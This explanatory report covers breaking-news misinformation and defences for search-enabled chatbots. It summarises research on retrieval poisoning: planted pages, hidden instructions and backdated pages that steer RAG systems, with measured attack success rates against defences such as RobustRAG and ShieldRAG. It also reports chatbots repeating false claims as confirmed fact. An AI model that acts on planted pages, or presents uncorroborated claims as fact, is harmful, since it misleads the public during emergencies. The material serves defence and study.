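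By then, the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had repeated the claim. NewsGuard rated their reliability at 75 and 100 out of 100, respectively. Six days after the claim first appeared, Talbot and Olson asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data showed that China had sent military aid, and six said it did. Perplexity's automated account on X told users that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing.

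Cargolux had published its denial on its own website. A list limited to news organisations would have included the outlets that repeated the claim but excluded the company that could disprove it. A better list would also include organisations with direct knowledge of particular subjects, such as airlines for their own flights. But a company's denial may be self-serving, so a system should treat it as evidence but not as conclusive.

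There is no public evidence that anyone planted the cargo-flight claim in those outlets. But a list of approved sources makes the outlets on it more attractive targets, because one careless article on an approved site can spread a false claim more effectively than many fake newspapers. Storm-1516 already appears to pay real foreign outlets to run its stories.

### The arithmetic of corroboration

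Requiring several sources to agree should reduce the damage from one outlet's mistake. Suppose each of three outlets gets a certain kind of fact wrong one time in ten. If they err independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the other two copied the first, all three are wrong whenever the first is, so the chance is still one in ten.

Most cases lie in between. Suppose that each of the other two outlets copies the first some of the time and otherwise checks for itself. If e is the error rate and c is the chance of copying, then:

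chance that all three are wrong = e × (c + (1 − c) × e)²

| Chance that each later outlet copied | Chance that all three are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even if each later outlet copies only a quarter of the time, the risk is about ten times higher than for independent outlets. Copying is probably common in a coverage gap, since newsrooms are in a hurry and few have anyone at the scene.

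The wording of a search can also make a false claim look corroborated, even if no outlet copied another. Suppose 100 outlets report who disarmed a gunman, and three give the same wrong name. A search for the man who disarmed the gunman finds mostly correct reports, but a search for the wrong name finds the three mistaken ones, which all agree. A system should look for corroboration with a neutral query about the event rather than with the name it is trying to check.

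### How a system could detect copying

Shared wording is the easiest evidence to measure. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called TrustRAG, which converts each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups pages whose numbers are close. Within each group, it measures word overlap using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between.

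Neither measurement is enough. Two honest reports of the same event will have similar meanings, and Wei and colleagues found that planted pages were often close in meaning to genuine ones. An AI model can also reword a copied article so that little of the original wording remains. Many newspapers legitimately print the same news agency report. A system should count those copies as one source but has no reason to discard them.

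Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin than shared facts. Reporters working independently can both find the right name, but two reports with the same invented age and the same wrong start time almost certainly come from one source. A system can recognise a shared mistake only after it has some reliable facts to compare, though an odd detail that appears nowhere else can raise suspicion earlier.

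A system can also check which sources a report cites and when it was published. If Reuters cites CNBC for a claim, the two reports count as one source for it, however reputable both are. Domain registration records can reveal common ownership. Mashood and Nabeel found that 77.9% of attackers' domains belonged to a batch of at least five with the same registrar and registration date. But strangers also register domains on the same day, so a match should prompt a closer look, not be taken as proof of common ownership.

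After grouping the pages by origin, the system would count the groups instead of the pages. It will sometimes miss a shared origin. If an anonymous video inspired three articles but none of them mentions it, they would look like three independent reports.

### Answering from each page separately

Researchers have built several defences that compare pages when a chatbot writes an answer. The names of these defences usually end in RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, which means writing answers from retrieved pages.

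RobustRAG, from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, was the first for which anyone could prove a guarantee. Normally, a model reads all the pages together, so one malicious page can affect how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG separates them:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups.
2. The model answers the question once from each group, without seeing the others.
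3. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. The model writes a final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

A planted page can influence only its own group's answer, so it can add at most one to any keyword's count. In tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions from news quizzes, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when not under attack. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a limited number of malicious passages contained.

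Reducing answers to keywords loses information, which matters for long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but replaces the keyword count with a second model, which compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't conflict, and the chatbot writes the final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the system prefers the one whose pages the search engine ranked higher.

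Shen and colleagues tested this by corrupting one page out of ten. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on RealtimeQA:

| Method | No attack | Top page corrupted | Lowest page corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and it recovered most or all of the accuracy that an attack took away. The corrupted page in this test contained hidden instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for pages with false statements. They assume that highly ranked pages are harder for attackers to corrupt. That is reasonable for established topics, but ranking by freshness may put a planted page at the top in the first hours after an event.

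Wei and colleagues' own defence, ShieldRAG, adds a second round of searching. It first removes pages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question. The model then produces a candidate answer from each remaining page, and ShieldRAG runs a new search for each candidate, excluding pages it has already used. Finally, the model filters out unsupported claims and combines the rest with information from its training.

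The researchers compared ShieldRAG with earlier methods, including Astute RAG, which also compares the pages with the model's own knowledge. For each question, the system first retrieved five pages from a collection to which the researchers had added up to five planted pages. The table shows the share of answers that repeated the attacker's claim when a small Llama model answered 100 questions from the HotpotQA dataset.

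| Defence | 1 planted page | 3 planted pages | 5 planted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 64% | 88% |
| RobustRAG | 22% | 43% | 84% |
| Astute RAG | 11% | 14% | 44% |
| TrustRAG | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| ShieldRAG | 9% | 10% | 14% |

RobustRAG fails as the planted pages become the majority, while ShieldRAG holds up well. But the model could already answer many of these questions from memory. On one question set, it answered 57% correctly using ShieldRAG with five planted pages, and 56% without retrieving any pages. On the two other sets, ShieldRAG under this attack did slightly worse than the model from memory. The defence therefore helped the model resist the planted pages, but left it about as accurate as if it had never searched. The model would have no memory of an event that happened this evening, so it could not answer questions about it this way.

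When Wei and colleagues removed the step in which the model writes down information from memory, the success rate of attacks rose from 14% to 21%. That probably understates how much the defence relies on memory, because the model could still draw on it when writing the final answer.

### When the planted page is the only page

Methods that look for a majority assume that good pages outnumber bad ones. Xiang and colleagues write that otherwise "even humans cannot provide an accurate response" from the retrieved passages alone. Shen and colleagues' main proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages. But in a data void, the attacker may control every page that answers the question.

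ReliabilityRAG can fail when the planted page is the only one that answers the question. Suppose a user asks who Edward Crabtree is, and the search returns the planted page and nine pages about other people or about the attack in general. The model reads each page separately and answers "I don't know" for the nine irrelevant ones, which the system then removes so that they don't distort the comparison. Only the planted page is left. Since no other page contradicts it, it forms the largest consistent set, and the chatbot writes its answer from it.

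ShieldRAG's extra searches would help if a user asked who disarmed the gunman and some pages said it was Ahmed al Ahmed, because the system would then investigate both him and Crabtree. If the user asks only about Crabtree, every candidate answer is likely to be about Crabtree, and the new searches may find only copies of the false story.

The simplest remedy is for the chatbot not to state a claim as fact until at least two independent sources support it. Guerra and colleagues published only one page for each invented claim, so this rule would in principle have stopped every false answer in their experiment. An attacker could respond by publishing several pages, and the rule's effectiveness would then depend on how well the system detected copying.

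Requiring a minimum number of sources also delays accurate reports, because the first newsroom to report a fact has no corroboration yet. In the earlier invented example, the first reliable report can be found from hour 10. If a second takes another hour, about 30,000 more searches get no confirmed answer. For urgent information such as an evacuation order, a system could accept the responsible authority as its only source.

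### What curated evidence can achieve

A company could have its chatbot answer from a collection that people have already checked, rather than filter the open web. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test of this approach. DeVerna and three colleagues gave 15 language models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

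The models were scored with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight, so a model can't score well just by choosing the most common one. Using only their own knowledge, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning at length added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's often failed to find useful sources.

The researchers then supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own fact-checks. The best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, and the average improvement across all models was 233%. But these summaries came from the articles that had determined the ratings, so the models were largely looking up existing answers. The study is good evidence that models can use a reliable collection when it covers the claim. It doesn't show that they could judge a new claim, and the researchers warn that performance on breaking news could be worse.

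During a coverage gap, the collection would have no entry for the event until someone added one. It could still help with old rumours that resurface, such as the "crisis actor" story after mass shootings.

### Who else a quarantine keeps out

After the Sutherland Springs shooting, the San Antonio Express and a few blogs corrected the false claim about antifa well before the Washington Post did. A list of famous national outlets would have excluded these earlier corrections. A new local news site might publish the only accurate report of a flood in its town and still fail every test described here, because it has no history, no rating and no second outlet to confirm its story.

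Eyewitnesses fare even worse when systems hold back unknown sources. The genuine video of Ahmed disarming a gunman was circulating on X within about an hour, long before most people had heard his name. A system that ignored unknown accounts would have missed the best evidence of what happened. A system could instead treat such footage as a lead and have people compare it with maps or other recordings before a chatbot relies on it.

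Approved lists also reflect the choices of the people who make them. Nearly 99% of the time, the search-enabled models in the Stanford study cited sources that NewsGuard considered generally credible, but those sources leaned left by the standards of American politics. The lean remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact, the most frequently cited source. They could not tell whether the cause was the models, the search systems or the range of sources available online. Whatever the cause, a reader who distrusts those outlets may not trust a chatbot that relies on them.

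Holding back unrated sources probably does the most harm in languages with few rated ones. Someone has to read an outlet's work before rating it, and companies have less commercial reason to pay for that in Gaelic than in English. If a list leaves out most outlets in a language, a chatbot must either decline to answer or translate foreign reports, whose details can differ, as happened with the Hindi questions in Suzgun and colleagues' test. But admitting every unrated site would let in the Pravda network, which already publishes in some of these languages.

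Companies can reduce these drawbacks by giving a source less weight instead of excluding it. They can also have raters assess local outlets before news breaks. Nobody can predict which town will be in the news next, but its newspaper usually exists already.

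## Signed origins and watermarks

A source quarantine may hold back an eyewitness's genuine video because nobody knows the person who posted it. Provenance records and watermarks provide evidence about the file itself. A provenance record is signed data, which photographers and publishers can attach to a file, stating who made or published it, when, and with what tool. A watermark is a hidden signal that AI companies add to the text, images, sound or video their tools generate, so that people can recognise it using a detector.

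### From the camera to the reader

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members. According to C2PA's explainer (2025), a record consists of statements about a file and a digital signature covering them. The signer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. One statement must contain a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches.

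A news photograph might go through four steps:

1. **Capture.** The camera records that it created the picture, computes the hash and signs the record. If it is online, it can also get a signed timestamp from an independent authority. A camera that is offline can add one later, provided its signing certificate hasn't expired.
2. **Editing.** A picture editor crops the photo. The software writes a new record that lists the edit and points to the original, then signs it. The editor can remove some details, such as information about the camera, but the new record has to note the removal. The rules don't allow anyone to remove the list of edits this way.
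3. **Publishing.** The publisher signs the final version and can store a copy of the record in an online repository.
4. **Checking.** A browser, newsroom or search engine recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list.

The signature normally identifies the camera or software rather than a person. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an addition that lets a named person or organisation prove their role in making the file. Without such an addition, a record may show which program exported a picture but not which newspaper published it.

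### What a record proves in the first hours

Grok mistook the genuine video from Bondi Beach for an old clip. A record from the phone that filmed it could have shown that it was taken that evening. The independent timestamp alone would not have been enough, because it shows only that a file existed by a certain time. The evidence that the video was no older would come from the phone's clock, so the checker would have to trust the phone.

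Old footage with a new caption is a common problem in breaking news. In an example from C2PA's guidance for software makers, someone removes the provenance record from an old video of civil unrest, attaches a new one and presents the video as recent. A suspicious news producer searches a repository for matching footage and finds the original record, which has an earlier timestamp. The search works only if the person who filmed the original stored a record there.

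A valid record can also accompany a misleading picture. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph a generated image on a screen, and the record would correctly show that the camera took the photograph. The specification from C2PA (2025) includes a code for reporting that a picture's depth data doesn't match the scene, which could expose some of these cases. If a genuine photograph has a false caption, the record wouldn't reveal that. C2PA says its records do not indicate whether the information in them is true.

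Signatures could help more when the only question is who issued a statement. If the construction company Vinci had signed its press releases, editors who received the false one in 2016 could have noticed the missing signature in seconds, without phoning anyone. Vinci would have had to sign every release, though, because a missing signature means little when a company signs only some of them.

A signature also shows only that somebody used the key. The hackers who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 could have issued a signed false report if they had also gained control of the agency's signing system. The agency could then have had its certificate revoked, but probably not within the three minutes it took share prices to fall.

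### How an image watermark works

Google's SynthID is the most widely used watermark for which detailed results are public. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images. After an AI model produces a picture, a separate neural network, the encoder, adds a pattern to the pixels that is meant to be invisible. Another network, the decoder, scores how likely a picture is to contain the pattern, without needing the original picture for comparison. It can also read a short hidden message, which might identify the model that made the image.

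The operator has to choose a threshold score above which the detector reports a watermark. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more marked pictures but also flags more unmarked ones. The operator can also set two thresholds and treat scores between them as inconclusive.

Gowal and colleagues tested a version that Google offers to partners, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, such as compression and colour changes. They set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The table compares Google's version with WAM, a Meta watermark that had the next best overall score.

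| Edits to the marked pictures | SynthID found | WAM found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 edits, at random strengths | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 edits, at their harshest | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations of edits, at their harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% |

This is strong evidence that the mark survives ordinary handling, although Google was testing its own product. The table does not cover deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues discuss those separately and write that perfect security is impossible, so they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

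Someone could also forge a watermark on a genuine picture to make it look AI-generated. In a coverage gap, that could discredit the best eyewitness evidence. One defence is for the company to store a fingerprint of each image it generates, a set of numbers describing the picture, and to require both a matching fingerprint and a watermark before identifying an image as its own. Storing and searching billions of fingerprints is expensive, and false matches become more common as the collection grows.

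### How a text watermark works

SynthID also marks text, by influencing the choice of words, as Rijo explains in *Explaining SynthID* (2026). A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and often several would do equally well. In a simple scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the candidates are split into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. The sentences look normal to readers, but a detector with the key can repeat the split and count how many words came from the favoured half. SynthID uses a more elaborate method, in which candidate words go through a kind of knockout tournament, but it relies on the same kind of statistical evidence.

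Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose that about 50% of the words in ordinary text fall in the favoured half, compared with 60% in marked text. A marked passage of 50 words would have about 30 favoured words, but about one in ten ordinary passages of that length would have at least as many by chance. A marked passage of 500 words would have about 300, and fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary passages of that length would have at least as many. A detector might therefore recognise a long article but be unable to judge a headline or a short post.

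Factual writing is harder to watermark than fiction because a name or date may have only one correct wording. Rewriting an article with another model, or translating it, can also remove most of the watermark.

### What a clean scan means

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, lists photos, video and audio, but not text, as the media the site checks for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

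The number of watermarked files has risen quickly. Gowal and colleagues reported over 10 billion images and video frames in October 2025. By May 2026, Google was reporting more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). By October, the total was more than 180 billion items, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026). These totals don't show what share of generated content is watermarked. The share is probably lower among deliberate fakes, since their makers can choose a tool that adds no watermark.

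That share determines what people can learn when the detector finds nothing. Suppose a picture has a 30% chance of being AI-generated before the scan, and the detector finds every readable mark but wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

| Share of generated pictures with a readable mark | Chance that the picture is generated after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
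| 90% | 4% |

If only a fifth of generated pictures have a mark, a clean scan hardly changes the chance that a picture was generated. Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) also says that a clean scan can't prove that a person made the file. A detected mark is much stronger evidence. Even at that share, it raises the chance that the picture was generated from 30% to about 99%.

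Detecting a watermark could be very useful to someone trying to refute a fake. If the tool that made the Slovak vote-rigging recording had added a watermark, fact-checkers could have shown within minutes that the recording was generated. If the tool hadn't added one, a scan might have made matters worse, because people could have presented the lack of a watermark as proof that the recording was real.

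The detector can correctly flag a picture of a real event. Simons notes that it looks for files created or edited with AI. A genuine photograph of an attack could therefore be marked because an eyewitness brightened it with an AI tool. A search engine that hid every marked picture would hide some real evidence.

### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

C2PA acknowledges that older or incompatible platforms routinely remove or corrupt provenance records, and says this is common on social media. When a platform resizes a picture to fit a phone screen, the file changes and the new copy no longer has a valid record. The platform usually isn't trying to hide anything. Some news publishers also strip data from their pictures. C2PA's guidance names The New York Times as one of them and links to a 2019 survey of news sites. Neither C2PA document gives figures for how often platforms remove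 records today.

An invisible watermark can also help. The publisher stores the provenance record in a repository and hides an identifier in the picture. Software can later read the identifier, even from a resized copy, and retrieve the record. If there is no watermark, the software can search for a picture with a similar fingerprint, but C2PA recommends that a person check the match. A newsroom verifying one video can manage that check, but it would be slow for a platform receiving thousands of clips in the first hour after an attack.

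Even if the marks survive, people need to see them. Google added checks for SynthID and C2PA records to several products in 2026, including Search and Chrome, according to Tarre. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) lists Search, Chrome and the Gemini chatbot as offering SynthID detection. Built-in checks are more convenient than a separate website, but people who don't doubt a picture are unlikely to check it. The public SynthID site also bars bulk queries, according to Rijo, so other companies can't use it to screen everything their users post.

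Gowal and colleagues expect detectors eventually to run automatically on most of what people share online. That would be much more useful in a coverage gap, because a platform could label a picture before it spread. But even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a platform that scanned a million genuine photographs would wrongly label about 1,000 of them.

### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act should increase the share of generated content that is marked. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the sound, images, video and text it produces in a form that software can detect. It also requires those who use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest to disclose that they used AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

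These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July postponed some of its other requirements, according to the law firm Cobalt. The European Commission has issued guidelines on Article 50, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

CrawlQ (2026) and Tech Jacks Solutions both report a four-month extension of the deadline to comply with the marking duty, to 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market before 2 August. Both wrote before the amending law was officially published. If the final text kept that date, the duty does not cover older systems until then, and it is too early to know how many companies comply.

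The law will probably most affect people who use mainstream tools without thinking about marks. A state-backed influence operation outside the EU has little reason to obey it, and can run a model without a watermark on its own computers. A fake newspaper can also claim exemption from the disclosure rule by saying that an editor reviewed its articles.

### Why a planted text page is the hard case

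The article that falsely named "Edward Crabtree" as the hero of Bondi Beach misled people through its text. Someone could have typed that text by hand even if every camera signed its pictures and every AI company marked its output. A text watermark would have shown at most that a model generated the text. That is little help in judging whether the text is true, because honest publishers also use AI to write and translate.

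Attaching a record to text also poses practical problems. C2PA added support for plain text files in December 2025. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods in a later version of the standard, including one for ordinary web pages. Another turns the record into invisible characters, which can survive copying and pasting.

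Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that the invisible characters break the rules of Unicode, the standard that gives each written character a number. They concede that the method is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. A more serious problem may be that a chatbot's software extracts the readable words from a page and discards the rest. Claude's search results, for example, don't include a signature. Signing an article makes no difference to the chatbot's answer unless the search system checks the signature first and passes on the result.

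#### What a signed article would add

Browsers already do a similar check on secure websites, using a certificate to confirm that a page comes from the address in the address bar. The Crabtree site could have passed that check, because the page did come from thedailyaus.world. The certificate doesn't show whether that address belongs to the real outlet, The Daily Aus.

If a newspaper signed its articles, a search system that found a copy on a forum or in an aggregator could confirm that the newspaper had published exactly those words. It could also count all the copies as one source when looking for corroboration. The makers of the Crabtree site could not have produced The Daily Aus's signature, but they could have signed the article under a name of their own. A search system would still have had to judge whether to trust that unknown publisher.

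Signatures would therefore work best against impersonation of publishers that always sign their articles. A search system could keep a list of these publishers and treat any unsigned article under one of their names as suspect. Applying that rule to all publishers would hold back nearly all real news as long as most of them sign nothing.

#### Dates that a page can't invent

Publishers can put any date on a page, and Fang and colleagues found that a false date can raise the page in a language model's ranking. An independent timestamping authority receives a hash of the page and signs it together with the current time, so the publisher can't obtain a backdated timestamp.

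Timestamping prevents a page from looking older than it is, but not from looking newer. Anyone can get a new timestamp for an old text, so timestamping is a weak defence against pages that exploit freshness ranking. It is more useful for working out who copied whom. If a local paper's report has a timestamp of 8 p.m., the paper cannot have copied it from anything written later. If a planted page is dated 7.30 p.m. but has no timestamp before 10, a search system has no good reason to treat it as the earlier source.

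A search engine can get similar evidence without publishers' help by recording when it first indexed each page. That record also sets a latest possible date for the page, though the actual date may be hours earlier if the crawler was slow.

A timestamp would have correctly shown that the Crabtree article was online on the evening of the attack, but it would not have exposed the article as false.

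#### Visible signs of origin

Most pages give only unsigned details of their origin, such as a byline, a date and a contact page. Guerra and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT is more likely to retrieve pages with such details. They used questions from BrowseComp, a test designed to make chatbots search the web, which lists relevant pages for each question. They compared 894 listed pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with 4,153 that it had not, and allowed for 14 other features of the pages.

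Pages with clear details of origin had slightly lower odds of being retrieved (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval about 0.82 to 0.95). With those details, a page that otherwise had a 50% chance of retrieval would have about a 47% chance. Among the pages ChatGPT retrieved, those with clear details of origin also had slightly lower odds of being cited (odds ratio 0.91), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

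This correlation doesn't show that adding a byline makes ChatGPT less likely to retrieve a page, because pages with bylines may differ from others in ways the analysis didn't capture. The analysis also didn't cover planted pages or questions about breaking news. But it found no sign that ChatGPT favored publishers that identified themselves.

It would be risky for a chatbot to favor pages with these details anyway, because they are easy to fake. Even the Crabtree article named a supposed reporter. A signature is harder to fake than a byline, but that helps a chatbot only if its software verifies the signature instead of reading the name on the page.

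## Publishing reliable facts sooner and correcting answers afterwards

A search system that verifies signatures or looks for corroboration still needs a reliable page to find. Officials and newsrooms can shorten the coverage gap by publishing that page sooner. If they publish too late for the first people who search, a correction can still change the answers given to people who search later.

### Saying what is known and what isn't

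Police can rarely explain an attack within an hour, but they can usually confirm something. In an early statement, they might say that they have arrested a man, give his age, and add that they don't yet know his motive. Saying that the motive is unknown is useful too, because a chatbot can then cite the police when it answers that nobody knows yet. Otherwise, the only pages about the motive may be by people who claim to know it.

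On 26 May 2025, a driver hit crowds at a football parade in Liverpool. Within about two hours, Merseyside Police said they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man from the area. Full Fact (2026) notes that police had not previously released such details so early, and cites analysis suggesting that this helped to limit false stories. In the earlier invented example, where searches halve every six hours, about 21% of searches happen in the first two hours. But Liverpool is a single case with no comparison, and the truth happened to contradict the rumours. A prompt statement might calm people much less when the facts partly fit what they already suspect.

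A false name for the suspect spread after the Southport attack. The attack led the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, and the National Police Chiefs' Council to issue interim national guidance in August 2025. According to the College's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025), the guidance encouraged forces to confirm the nationality or ethnicity of people charged in high-profile or sensitive cases. Reasons for doing so could include a risk to public safety, false claims that were raising tension, or heavy media interest. The Home Office would decide whether to confirm anyone's immigration status.

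Waiting for a charge before releasing facts is a serious weakness during a coverage gap. Police in England can normally hold a suspect for up to 24 hours before charging them, or up to 96 hours in serious cases if a court agrees. In the invented example, 94% of searches happen within the first 24 hours. Diana Johnson, then policing minister, agreed that misinformation could still spread before a charge, according to DESIblitz's *Police Told to Consider Revealing Ethnicity of Suspects*.

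The College of Policing's final guidance, *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes*, published in February 2026, partly fixes this. Under the guidance, forces can consider disclosing a suspect's nationality and ethnicity on arrest in high-profile cases, and should confirm both on charge. They can also give a suspect's age, gender and home town on arrest.

Police should, however, name a suspect before charge only in exceptional circumstances. If a journalist asks about a particular name, the standard reply is "we neither confirm nor deny", because if police denied every wrong name, their refusal to deny one would confirm it. But this reply can leave a planted name uncontradicted for days. The guidance does tell senior officers to consider further steps once someone has published a name, whether right or wrong, and police did reject the false name after the Southport attack.

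A stabbing on a train near Huntingdon on 1 November 2025 shows both the value and the risk of releasing facts early. The next morning, police gave the ages, nationalities and ethnicities of two arrested men and said both were born in Britain. Later that day they released one of the men after concluding he was not involved (Cyprus Mail, *UK train stabbings injure nine, police arrest two suspects*, 2025). Police had not named him, which limited the harm. The disclosure didn't end the rumours. Five days after the attack, Atkinson (2025), in *Immigrants falsely linked to UK train stabbing*, found Australian social media users still blaming "African immigrants". A reliable page can correct search answers but does little for people who don't search.

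### Fair trials and prejudice

One objection to early disclosure is that it might prejudice jurors. Keir Starmer, prime minister at the time of the Southport attack, later defended the authorities' silence by saying the law had forbidden anyone to reveal details sooner. Jonathan Hall, who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, thought it would have been "far better" to share more. The spiked opinion piece *The police’s selective silence on the ethnicity of suspects* (2025) quotes both and sides with Hall.

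The Law Commission's *Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025) explains that a publication breaks the rule on active cases if it creates a substantial risk of seriously impeding or prejudicing justice. The commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, thinks publishing a suspect's name, age, nationality or ethnicity generally won't create that risk, but it doesn't call any category always safe. Immigration status, for example, might prejudice a trial for immigration offences. Starmer's argument therefore seems weak for basic details, and stronger for evidence such as what police found in a suspect's home.

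The commission also recommends applying this rule from charge rather than arrest. That would give newsrooms more freedom in the hours when most people are searching, though deliberately interfering with justice before a suspect is charged would still be contempt. The government has to decide whether to change the law.

Critics also object that disclosure encourages prejudice against whole groups. The family of one of the girls killed in Southport called ethnicity "completely irrelevant", according to Hyphen's *What you need to know about plans to disclose suspects’ ethnicity* (2025). BME National's *Open letter calling on the Home Secretary* (2025), from a coalition of racial justice and migrants' rights groups, asked the government and police chiefs to withdraw the interim guidance. The coalition found that use of "asylum seeker" in news articles on serious crime had increased fivefold between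 mid-August to mid-November 2023 and the same period in 2025.

That is weak evidence against the guidance. Asylum had become a much bigger story by 2025, with protests outside a hotel in Epping, and the guidance left decisions about disclosing immigration status to the Home Office. The letter's stronger point is that nobody has shown that disclosure prevents unrest.

Police will find it hard to fill the information gap and satisfy both objections. If police disclose ethnicity only when it disproves a rumour, people will soon treat silence as confirmation. A consistent rule avoids that, but it means publishing ethnicity in many cases where it has nothing to do with the crime.

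### Pages that exist before the facts do

A news organisation can open a live page within minutes of an event and keep adding to it at the same web address. Once a search engine has indexed the page, it can pick up new facts by revisiting it instead of having to discover another page. But a long live page mixes current facts with early mistakes. A chatbot that extracts one passage may take an old one, so a short, dated summary at the top probably matters more for a chatbot than for a human reader.

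Officials can prepare even earlier for events they can foresee. Full Fact describes how false claims about the result of a by-election in Caerphilly in October 2025 circulated while people were still voting, in a format that made them look as if they came from Google. An election office could publish a page weeks before a vote saying when counting starts and where it will announce the result. That page would contradict any "result" that appeared before the count, without anyone having to investigate the claim first.

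A police force can decide before an attack who will write the public statement, who will approve it at night and where it will appear. The College of Policing's *New standards for police communications published* (2026) says all forces must now plan their communications for major incidents.

Where the statement appears affects both who finds it and who believes it. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, people chose up to three institutions they would trust most for information in a national emergency. The police came first with 37%, followed by the mainstream media with 31%, while only 3% chose AI tools. It would therefore help if chatbots made it obvious when a fact comes from the police.

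An early statement is hard to word when a false name is already circulating. A page that never mentions the name may not come up when people search for it, as happened with "Edward Crabtree" after the Bondi Beach attack. But mentioning the name can spread it, and the College of Policing's *Managing information disorder* tells forces to avoid amplifying falsehoods. A reasonable compromise is to leave the name out until many people are searching for it, then publish a denial whose headline starts with the true fact.

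### Which pages to publish first

Defenders also need to know whether their pages are outranking the false ones. Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, in *Data Void Exploits*, first presented in 2024, propose a simple measure. A program takes the top 50 search results for a query and uses a language model, ChatGPT-3.5, to label each page as false material, a reply to it, or irrelevant. Each page then scores 1 divided by its rank, and the program adds up the scores for each side:

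score = 1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + …

If false pages are in places 1 and 4, their score is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Three replies in places 2, 3 and 5 score about 1.03, so the false pages score higher even though there are fewer of them. This weighting makes sense because people are much more likely to read the top result than the fifth.

Mannino and colleagues tested the measure on searches for Nellie Ohr, an American researcher whose name appeared in a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump's links with Russia. Pages attacking the investigation filled the results first. Pages responding to them then rose and fell relative to them for about two years before the ranking settled. The responses scored highest when searches for the name peaked, which the researchers attribute to major newspapers debunking the theory.

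They reconstructed this history by searching Google repeatedly with later and later cut-off dates. This only approximates what people saw, because today's Google ranks the old pages and some may have disappeared since. The method also produced monthly snapshots, which are far too infrequent to track an attack. But a newsroom could run the same calculation every few minutes during an event, without private data from the search company.

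The researchers then simulated a contest. On each turn, a "disinformer" and a "mitigator" both add a page from their own fixed collection, and a search engine ranks everything published so far. Each page has a cost in proportion to its influence, measured by things like how many links it has. The mitigator can follow one of three strategies:

- **Random:** publish any available page.
- **Greedy:** publish the most relevant and influential pages first, whatever they cost.
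- **Multiobjective:** do the same, but count a page's cost against it.

The greedy strategy did better than the random one 95% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the mitigator beat the disinformer, since a strategy can improve on random choices and still lose. The multiobjective strategy also generally improved on random choices, and it cost less than the greedy one in the early turns. Mannino and colleagues recommend it when money is short. They show the costs only as curves, in units of page influence, so a police force or newsroom can't use the results to estimate how much money or staff time a campaign would need.

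The order of publication matters most at the start, because each side has a fixed set of pages and a mitigator who keeps going eventually publishes the same ones under any strategy. In a coverage gap, most people search early, so there is a strong case for putting the first statement on the best-connected site available. For example, a police force might ask a national broadcaster to link to its statement before writing five more pages of its own.

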